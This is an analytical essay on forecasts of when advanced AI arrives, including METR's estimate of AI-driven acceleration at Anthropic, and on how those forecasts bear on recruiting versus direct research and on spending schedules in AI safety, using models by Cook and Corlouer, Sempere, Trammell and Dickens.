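Published forecasts run from next year to the middle of the century, partly because they are about different events.

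The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. One of its milestones is an automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought this was too confident, and in August he lowered the probabilities to 60% and 80%. In the same update, AI Futures Project decided that its future forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its earlier forecasts had been unclear on this point.

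The group's timelines became much shorter in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This roughly means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only an even chance before 2029. In November the group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating" AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

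They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, which had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

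Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers its estimates very uncertain, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The index behind the 1.9 figure measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also thinks the estimate could be too low if automating more research speeds up progress further. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

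Lifland and colleagues wrote their update in a hurry and say it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt these would overturn the main conclusions. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, and they don't yet know why it was wrong. Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they keep only the model runs that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027. The evidence favours shorter timelines, but the model's recent error makes it a weak guide to the next year.

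How much anyone should change their views depends on what they believed before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi found METR's results unsurprising and changed his views only slightly. He was more surprised that well-informed people hadn't expected them, including Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, gets a very different answer. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that its panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050. Under the panel's demanding definition, AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.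 The survey ended in May, six months before METR's report. Lee contrasts the survey with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual industry review whose prediction of AGI in 2027 is hard to score because the review doesn't define AGI.

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, falls in between. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that early in the year Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, whereas its median in 2020 was about 50 years away. Even within Metaculus, the date depends on the event being forecast. In July the median was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" but August 2028 for "weakly general AI".

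Ord's forecast is the most relevant here because it is for transformative AI itself, defined much as in *Broad Timelines*. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that his median was 2038, and that he couldn't rule out transformative AI arriving within nine months, though he thought this unlikely. He also expects a delay between very intelligent AI and transformative AI, because a newly trained system might resemble an outstanding graduate, who still needs between six months and 20 years of experience to do a senior job, depending on the job.

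### What the forecasts imply for recruiting

A forecast that gives an event probability p within t years implies an average hazard of −ln(1 − p)/t. The table applies the rule using this hazard, with t counted from the date of each forecast and base-case values for everything else.

| Forecast | Years ahead | Hazard rate | Return on a year of recruiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.2 |
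| 35% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | 1.1 | 0.38 | 0.7 |
| 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 | 3.4 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| Even chance of AGI by 2033 | 7 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| Even chance of transformative AI by 2038 | 12 | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| Even chance of AGI by 2050 | 24 | 0.03 | 3.8 |

Recruiting loses under the November forecasts, breaks even under Halstead's August forecast, and wins comfortably under the others. But the rows aren't forecasts of the same thing, and a constant hazard fits some of them badly.

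Halstead's two probabilities imply a hazard of 0.27 until 2030 but 0.14 between 2030 and 2035. If the hazard stays at 0.14 from then on, a year of recruiting returns about 1.3 researcher-years instead of 1.0.

The same change matters even more for the November forecasts. If top-expert-dominating AI doesn't arrive before 2028 and the hazard then falls to 0.14, the return is about 1.4 researcher-years for someone who starts from a probability of 35% and about 0.75 for someone who starts from 65%. The break-even probability is slightly over half. Members of the same group could therefore agree that AI might soon outperform every expert but disagree about whether to run a training programme next spring.

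For most recruits, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is also a better deadline than the arrival of an automated coder, because it is closer to when new human researchers would stop adding much. People would still have research to do after AI took over software engineering, particularly choosing questions and judging results. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in late 2027, anyone who starts a year of training now will have at most a few weeks of useful work. Work on laws, institutions or public understanding could stay useful for longer.

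The November forecasts also leave out any deliberate slowdown, though Lifland and colleagues consider one incredibly urgent. A slowdown by governments or companies would give recruits more time, so a recruiter who thinks one is likely should use a lower hazard than the one in the table.

### If work counts for more in some worlds

Averaging researcher-years treats a researcher-year as equally valuable whenever transformative AI arrives. If research is worth more when AI arrives soon, as Cotton-Barratt argued, the recruiter should give the early date more weight than its probability.

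The two-date example shows how much more. In the table, the later date stays at 15 years and the odds stay even, while the early date varies.

| Early date | Yield of a year's recruiting if AI arrives then | Extra value of early-world research at which direct work wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 5.3 times |
| 3 years | 0.9 | 30 times |

If the early date is three years away, almost no plausible weighting favours direct work, because recruiting loses so little if AI arrives then. If it is one or two years away, the answer depends on the weighting. In Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late AI, with the two equally likely, the early scenario counted for 15 times as much in one version and 3 times as much in the other. His scenarios were decades long, so these ratios are only a rough guide. A factor of 15 favours direct work at one or two years, and a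 factor of 3 barely favours it at one year.

The research group Forethought argues that this kind of comparison leaves out how valuable the future would be if there is no AI takeover. Its paper *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its newsletter carried as *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" here means how much good a given effort would do in each world, leaving aside how likely that world is. For efforts to prevent a takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. People who favour short timelines usually consider only the reduction in risk.

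The note then estimates how good the future would be on each timeline. Two contributors, Mia and Will, each multiplied four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe strikes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that those people don't later go wrong in working out or acting on their values. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable future, Mia's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. Will's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The future is worth about 30% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one by Mia's estimate, and about 50% more by Will's. The 2027 timeline scores lower than the 2035 one mainly because sudden progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 timeline scores lower mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, are likely to have more influence.

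Forethought acknowledges that these numbers are guesses. Mia describes most of her inputs as "illegible guesses", Will says he is particularly unsure of one of his, and his results are only a fifth to a third of hers. Forethought also concedes that the same exercise on a different day could have put the 2027 timeline first. The idea behind the exercise is sound, though, and it modestly affects the recruiter's decision. If success is worth 30% to 50% more in the later world, Cotton-Barratt's factor of 15 falls to between 10 and 12, and his factor of 3 falls to between 2 and 2.3. The lower factor now favours recruiting even when the early date is only a year away.

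Longer timelines also give resources time to compound. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, based on estimates of people and money, and thinks a similar pace could continue for 10 to 20 more years. At that pace, the community's resources would multiply by between 2.1 and 6 from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035. The benefit to field-builders is limited, because Forethought also expects governments and other funders to do more by then, leaving fewer great opportunities for anybody else. AI safety itself has recently grown by 25% a year or more.

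Forethought gives different advice to people with different resources. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably focus on short timelines, provided they can reduce the risk by at least 30% to 50% more there than on longer ones. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. With only a year or two left, there would be too few trained people and new projects to absorb tens of billions of dollars. A longer wait leaves time to build organisations and perhaps to hire AI workers. Forethought tentatively recommends even longer timelines for people who want to improve the future other than by preventing a takeover. It also rates outreach to school and university students as much less valuable if AI research is automated by 2027.

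A recruiter falls between Forethought's two main groups, researchers and funders. She can start today, like a researcher, but most of her results come later, like a funder's. If she is also a strong researcher, the case for planning around short timelines applies fully to her own work. If she is mainly good at running programmes, she would give up less research by recruiting and can reasonably plan for a later date.

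One commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* essay expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if timelines turn out to be long, but not the reverse. That seems right for most research. The model already accounts for it by counting the recruiter's year of direct work in full, whichever date is correct. Recruits can also adapt if they finish training in time.

Following the average can still leave the whole field unprepared. In the original two-date example, the average return on recruiting is 1.7 researcher-years just before the end of the third year, so if everyone followed it and AI arrived then, nobody would have done any research. Ord's advice to the field avoids this by having people specialise in different time horizons, so that the field as a whole is ready whether AI arrives next year or after 2040. He agrees that work aimed at short timelines is more neglected, but rejects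 telling everyone to choose projects that pay off within a year or two.

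## Models of when to stop growing and start spending

Optimal control solves for the whole schedule at once instead of the better option for each year separately, so this year's decision depends on what everyone will do later.

Suppose a field has two years left and 100 units of capacity (people, skills and money), and any capacity it doesn't use in the first year grows by 20%. If output is proportional to the capacity used, the field should save everything for the second year, as in the simplest model, where it switches abruptly from growing to spending. If output is proportional to the square root of the capacity used, the field should use 45 units in the first year and 65 in the second. At that split, the last unit used in the first year adds as much output as the 1.2 units it would have become by the second. If there is also a one-in-five chance that AI arrives before the second year,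 saving is less attractive, and the field should use 57 units in the first year.

When the plan covers many years, the method assigns a value to a unit of capacity at each date, much as the simplest model assigned a value, V, to one more researcher. At each date, the field should use capacity until the last unit used adds only as much as it would be worth if kept. The value of a unit has to fall as fast as capacity grows, because a unit kept today will be more than one unit next year. The planner knows how much capacity there is at the start, but knows the value of a unit only at the end, when anything left over is worthless. So a computer guesses a path for the whole period and adjusts it until it matches both the starting capacity and the final value. Cook and Corlouer warn that their program doesn't always find the best schedule.

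### A movement with no deadline

The model that Sempere developed with Philip Trammell follows two stocks, people and money. In the notation used so far, the number of people changes according to

dN/dt = β·(m^λ·(sN)^(1 − λ))^δ − aN.

Here s is the share of members who recruit, m is the money recruiters spend each year, and a is the attrition rate. The constant β measures how easy recruiting is, and λ measures how much it depends on money rather than people. The exponent δ is below 1, so doubling both the recruiters and their budget less than doubles the number of recruits. Money earns interest, and members with ordinary jobs can add to it. The remaining members do direct work, which also uses money. The best schedule maximises the value of all direct work from now on, with later work discounted.

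In a 2020 draft, Sempere used 0.44 for δ and 0.5 for λ. Doubling the recruiters and their budget then brings in 36% more recruits, and doubling the recruiters alone brings in 16% more. But doubling the movement doubles the number of people who leave, so a movement with a fixed budget eventually stops growing. Sempere kept δ below 1 because otherwise, if recruiting were cheap, the movement could take over the world almost instantly. The simplest model had the same fault of unchecked growth, which is how one researcher led to 16,200 researcher-years.

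Later versions differ on whether growth ends. In *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, extra money can't make up for a shortage of recruiters beyond a certain point, so the movement approaches a fixed size. In Sempere's 2021 draft, money substitutes for people more easily, and the movement can keep growing as recruiters become more productive. Either recruiting or direct work eventually takes nearly all the money in the first model and nearly all the labour in the second. If recruiting dominates, the outcome resembles a Ponzi scheme, although the number of people doing direct work can still rise while their share of the movement falls.

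This takes too long for the model to help someone who has to decide what to do before 2035. With one set of example values from the 2020 draft, the share of members doing direct work eventually falls by 0.8% a year, so it halves in about 84 years. With another set, halving takes about 3,500 years. Sempere considered periods of 1,000 to 10,000 years and thought that a movement on such a path should aim to last like Christianity or Confucianism. In his simulation, almost everyone starts by earning money because investments grow faster than wages, and the movement shrinks a little before it grows.

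The joint model's main results also apply only to a patient movement, meaning one whose discount rate is below the return on investments minus a multiple of labour productivity growth. The multiple measures how sharply the value of extra work diminishes. With a 6% return, 3% growth and a multiple of 1.1, as in one of Sempere's examples, the limit is 2.7% a year. The discount rate has to include the risk that AI arrives and ends the work. Even a median arrival date of 2050 implies an average hazard of about 2.9% a year, which is above that limit, so the movement is too impatient on any of the late-2026 forecasts. The model also leaves out a movement's ability to lower its own discount rate by preventing a catastrophe, which is the purpose of AI safety.

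With some inputs, Sempere's model gives no date to stop recruiting, the same flaw as in the rule for a constant hazard. His draft cites philosophers who recommend picking a large number of years and stopping after that. This doesn't suit a field that expects AI in about five years, though it may suit a movement planning for millennia.

### Crunching before an uncertain date

Cook and Corlouer built two models with an arrival date. The one they call the alternate model is closer to the recruiter's choice. It has a stock of capacity, K, made up of people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. A field can leave capacity to grow, or it can "crunch", using capacity at a rate x to produce work that helps immediately. Examples include putting safety ideas into current systems and asking favours of AI developers or policymakers. If C is the stock of such work, then

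dK/dt = r(t)·K − x

dC/dt = c(t)·x^η − 0.5·C.

The growth rate r(t) starts at 0.4 a year and falls towards 0.2. The returns exponent η is 0.3. The factor c(t) falls as more groups compete for influence, but never below half its original value. The chance that AI goes well when it arrives rises towards certainty along an S-shaped curve as the field does more work. The pair guessed that using half of all capacity in one year would give a 50% chance of success in the easy case, 25% in the medium case and 10% in the hard case if AI arrived that year. The best schedule maximises the chance of success averaged over possible arrival dates.

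These inputs pull in different directions. If the growth rate declines smoothly, capacity that nobody uses multiplies about 17-fold in ten years, which favours waiting. A returns exponent of 0.3 favours spreading the work out, because doubling a year's output takes ten times the capacity. The decay rate favours working late. At 0.5 a year, 61% of the work is still useful after one year, 37% after two and 8% after five. (The paper appears to give 37% for the first year, which is a slip.)

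The break-even formula, by contrast, counts a researcher-year in full no matter how early it comes. If the arrival date is known, a decay rate of 0.5 a year has the same effect as work rising in value at a rate of 0.5 a year, and it shortens the base-case horizon from 3.2 years to 2.0. How fast work loses value depends on the kind of work. A test written for one model may be useless two years later, while a good law or training method could last much longer. The pair's other model uses a decay rate of only 0.03 a year, which gives a horizon of 3.1 years.

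For a median arrival date of 2030, the best schedule crunches between 5% and 10% of capacity a year. For medians of 2040 and 2050, it crunches at most about 3% a year in the early decades. Capacity keeps growing at these rates, since a field that could grow at 0.4 a year gives up only an eighth to a quarter of its growth by crunching 5% to 10%. So in 2022, with a median eight years away, the model's best schedule put most effort into growth.

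### Why the heaviest crunching comes late

In every case Cook and Corlouer tried, the heaviest crunching begins after the most likely arrival date. One reader found this very counterintuitive and asked whether it refuted the model.

Part of the answer is that the likeliest date comes much earlier than the median. For this model, the pair defined the 2030 timeline as a 50% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2040. They fitted a log-normal curve to those two points. The curve rises quickly and has a long tail, so it peaks around 2024, six years before the median. The curves for the 2040 and 2050 timelines peak around 2027 and 2033. A field could start its heaviest crunching after the likeliest date and still be years ahead of the median.

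Growth is the rest of the pair's explanation. After the peak, the annual probability of arrival falls by at most about 13% a year on the 2030 curve, 6% on the 2040 curve and 4% on the 2050 curve, while unused capacity grows by at least 20% a year. Saving a unit for another year therefore makes it slightly less likely to matter but considerably larger. Some early work is still worthwhile because of diminishing returns, and waiting eventually stops being worthwhile because, on the S-shaped curve, more work adds little once success is nearly certain.

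The late peak follows from the assumptions, but the assumed growth rate is questionable. At the assumed rates, unused capacity would grow more than 700-fold between 2022 and 2050. If capacity were only a headcount, the 400 people McAleese counted in 2022 would become nearly 300,000. With a realistic ceiling on growth, waiting would stop being worthwhile much sooner, and the heaviest crunching would come earlier.

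### The money model

The pair use their main model to work out how fast a single funder should spend. The funder spends some money on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Influence loses half its value in 2.8 years, while research decays slowly. Influence also becomes more expensive as others compete for it, and the pair guessed that a dollar would eventually buy a fiftieth as much as it did in 2015. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AI arrives, and the chance of success is again an S-shaped function of preparedness.

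The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year until 2030.

| Difficulty, with the chance of success if AI arrived in 2022 | 2030 median | 2040 median | 2050 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The last row contains ranges because the paper gives different figures in different places. Actual spending at the time was at most about 3% a year.

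A harder problem favors faster spending when timelines are short and slower spending when they are long, probably because of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and AI is close, only a large, quick effort has much chance of making a difference. If AI is decades away, the funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

Following the best schedule instead of spending a constant 4% a year raises the chance of success by about 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, 15% with a 2040 median and 12% with a 2050 median. These are relative increases, so a 20% chance would rise to about 28% in the first case. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the increase is under 2%.

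Cook and Corlouer also varied the inputs one at a time. A higher discount rate or weaker diminishing returns means spending sooner. Slower investment growth means spending less each year, though still more than funders were spending. Ten times as much money roughly doubles the chance of success, from 0.32 to 0.67, and a tenth as much cuts it to 0.09. Spending faster is best both when research is easy to divide among many people and when it has to proceed in sequence. They couldn't explain the second result and left it for later work.

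They also tested a "fire alarm", a clear warning that AI is about to arrive. If the funder gets six months' notice and can spend a tenth of its money in that time, the chance of success rises by 36%. With a year's notice and a fifth of the money, it rises by 56%. Trammell found that the value of last-minute spending in the model wrongly depends on whether the user counts money in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assume no such spending. Trammell still thought the model's mistakes made its numbers unreliable, though he considered the general approach sound for someone who controls the whole budget.

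The high spending rates also depend on being sure about the inputs. When Cook later let nearly all of them vary at random, the best constant rate was only 4% to 6% a year. The best plan with one change of rate was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These simulations used few samples and allowed some last-minute spending, which Cook expected to lower the rates. Even so, for a funder who doesn't know how hard the problem is or when AI will arrive, these results are a better guide than the 35% figure.

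A recruiter can learn less from this model than from the alternate one. Its research stock includes skilled researchers, so money spent training them counts as research spending. The model therefore compares spending now with spending later, and doesn't distinguish a training programme from a research project.

### What it is worth to know the timeline

In a follow-up, Cook used both models to estimate the value of having the right timeline. He compared a short timeline (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). He found the best schedule for each, then calculated how well it would do if the other timeline were true. The table shows the chance of success, after a small discount for later dates.

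| Schedule followed | Money model, short timeline true | Money model, medium timeline true | Capacity model, short timeline true | Capacity model, medium timeline true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a short timeline | 0.213 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| Best for a medium timeline | 0.178 | 0.172 | 0.113 | 0.217 |

In the money model, a funder who wrongly believes in the medium timeline gains 20% by learning the truth and switching to the short schedule, while one who wrongly believes in the short timeline gains 35% by switching to the medium schedule. In the capacity model, the gains are 18% and 45%. Cook seems to have swapped the two in his summary, which gives 40% for switching to the short schedule and 20% for switching to the medium one.

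In the capacity model, crunching too early is a worse mistake than growing for too long. A field that crunches too early gives up years of fast growth, and much of its work has decayed by the time AI arrives. A field that grows for too long has done too little by then, but it has done some work. Of the two schedules, the short one is the better choice only for someone more than 77% confident in the short timeline. In the money model, the threshold is 56%. Both thresholds depend on Cook's guesses about growth and decay. If growth were slower or work lasted longer, a field would lose less by crunching early, and the threshold would probably be lower.

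Estimating the probability of a short timeline precisely matters much less than avoiding a confident mistake about it. Changing that probability by less than ten percentage points has almost no effect on the results, and raising it from 40% to 60% has only a small one. Cook adds that many kinds of crunching also build skills, so a field that crunches early may not lose as much growth as the model implies.

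### Why Dickens's model spends less

A simpler model by Michael Dickens, who writes about when philanthropists should give, implies that donors should be much more patient about spending. In it, a group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing how much research is necessary or when AI will arrive. Everyone dies if the donors haven't paid for enough research by the time AI arrives; otherwise, they can put their remaining money to good use.

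If the median date for AI's arrival is 2050, the best plan is to spend nothing while arrival is very unlikely, with spending peaking at about 3% a year as the median approaches. If the median is 100 years away, the best plan is to spend nothing for the first 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if the median is only ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1% to 2% a year after that if AI hasn't arrived.

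Dickens's model differs from Cook and Corlouer's mainly in giving value to leftover money. Dickens says that in an earlier version, where the only goal was to prevent extinction, donors spent a much larger share of their money each decade and in some cases spent everything at once. He added a use for leftover money because he thought it was trivial that donors should spend heavily on safety if they couldn't spend on anything else. The value of leftover money is a good reason for a philanthropist with other causes to spend less on safety. It has little bearing on a field of safety researchers, whose training is worth much less once their work no longer helps.

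Dickens also assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so they lose nothing by spending it all late. In Cook and Corlouer's model, doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research, so a late rush is wasteful and the funder has to start early. Dickens's model also omits the yearly rise in the price of influence, and it uses ten-year steps, so it can't represent a choice between three years and six.

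In reply to a question about recruiting, Dickens tried his model with labour in place of money. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that capacity-building returned 20% a year, and that the median was 2050. The best plan put all labour into capacity-building until 2050, then about 30% of each decade's labour into research. A field growing 20% a year takes about 25 years to grow a hundredfold, so on these assumptions research before 2050 would almost certainly have been too little to matter. Dickens wasn't sure that he had modelled labour correctly. The result also depends on the assumption that research is useless unless it reaches a fixed threshold. If smaller amounts also help, the case for three decades without research is much weaker.

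### The inputs four years on

Cook's admission that he had spent as little as five minutes on some inputs makes it worth checking them against what has happened since.

In October 2022, *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* put the effective altruism community's wealth at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. This was the first of the paper's estimates to go wrong, because FTX collapsed a few weeks later. One reader had pointed out that FTX's value "could easily fall by 90% in a big bear market". Without Bankman-Fried's wealth, the community had about half as much money. In the paper's sensitivity test, halving the money lowers the chance of success from 0.32 to 0.22.

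Bankman-Fried's fortune also inflated the growth rate. The pair calculated that the community's money had grown by 21% a year from $10 billion in 2015. Their figures give between 17% and 20%, depending on the months one counts from, and only 6% or 7% without Bankman-Fried. They had also tested a growth rate of 5%, which they called highly pessimistic, and the model's best schedule was still to spend faster than funders did at the time. Funding may now be about to rise, if Anthropic's shareholders give as much as some people expect. With ten times the money, the model's best schedule is to spend far more quickly.

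The growth rate for capacity has fit the data better. It implies that unused capacity would have multiplied by 2.9 in three years. McAleese's total headcount multiplied by 2.75 between 2022 and 2025, though his more reliable count of technical workers only doubled. The model also assumes that unused capacity grows by itself. But with the base-case attrition rate and generation time, full-time mentors would each have to bring in about 2.2 people a year for a field to grow at a rate of 0.4.

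The timeline curves had problems too. Cook and Corlouer warned that a log-normal curve gives AI little chance of arriving in the first few years, and that a higher chance would mean crunching more at the start. The 2040 and 2050 curves do give low early chances, about 5% and 1% for the first three years, but the alternate model's 2030 curve gives 12% for the first two. Because the 2030 curve has a long tail, someone who held it in 2022 and has since learned only that AI hasn't arrived should now have a median of about 2034. Many forecasters have instead moved their dates earlier because of what AI systems can now do, and the model cannot incorporate that kind of evidence.

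The pair thought the money model's biggest weakness was that it modelled research by people outside the community poorly. That weakness matters more now, because most recent safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences have no detectable link to a safety organisation. If outsiders do most of the work, the community's schedule matters less. The models also treat safety research as independent of AI capabilities, so they leave out agents that can do some of the research for a few dollars an hour.

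### A rough update

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these models with 2026 forecasts, but a simplified version of the alternate model needs only one formula. Suppose that AI has a constant hazard h, that unused capacity grows at a constant rate r, and that the chance of success rises in proportion to the stock of useful work. The best plan then crunches a fixed share of capacity each year,

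(h − ηr)/(1 − η).

The decay rate drops out because, under a constant hazard, decay reduces the value of work by the same proportion no matter when the field does it. If the formula gives zero or less, postponing the work always looks better, so there is no best plan. The table uses the original returns exponent of 0.3 and hazards from recent forecasts.

| Forecast | Hazard (h) | Capacity to crunch each year if r = 0.2 | If r = 0.4 |
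|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of transformative AI by 2038 | 0.06 | no best plan | no best plan |
| Even chance of AGI by 2033 | 0.10 | 6% | no best plan |
| 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 | 0.27 | 30% | 21% |
| 35% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | 0.38 | 46% | 37% |

These annual rates depend on the assumption of a constant hazard. They are also very sensitive to the forecast. If capacity grows at 0.2, moving from the second row to the third raises the share from 6% to 30%.

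In this version, capacity stops growing when the hazard h equals the growth rate r, because the field then crunches as fast as capacity would otherwise grow. With a hazard of 0.27, a field that could grow at 0.2 should run its capacity down, while one that could grow at 0.4 should keep growing. Without a training delay, the rule for a single recruiter gives the same answer, because the growth rate from full-time recruiting, b − a, must exceed the hazard.

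All these schedules are for a whole field, but one person controls only a small part of its budget. Commenting on Cook and Corlouer's work, Trammell said this puts that person in a strategic game with everyone else. Trammell (2021) modeled such a game and found that patient funders often invest everything for long periods while others spend. Cook thought that people working on AI risk have similar enough goals for a single planner to be a reasonable approximation.

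If Cook is right, a recruiter should compare the best schedule with what the field already does. Suppose that schedule puts half of all effort into growth, and the field currently puts in a fifth. The next person who could do either growth work or research should recruit full-time, because that would bring the field closer to the schedule than splitting her time evenly would. If the field later puts more than half its effort into growth, the next person should do research, even if the timeline hasn't changed.
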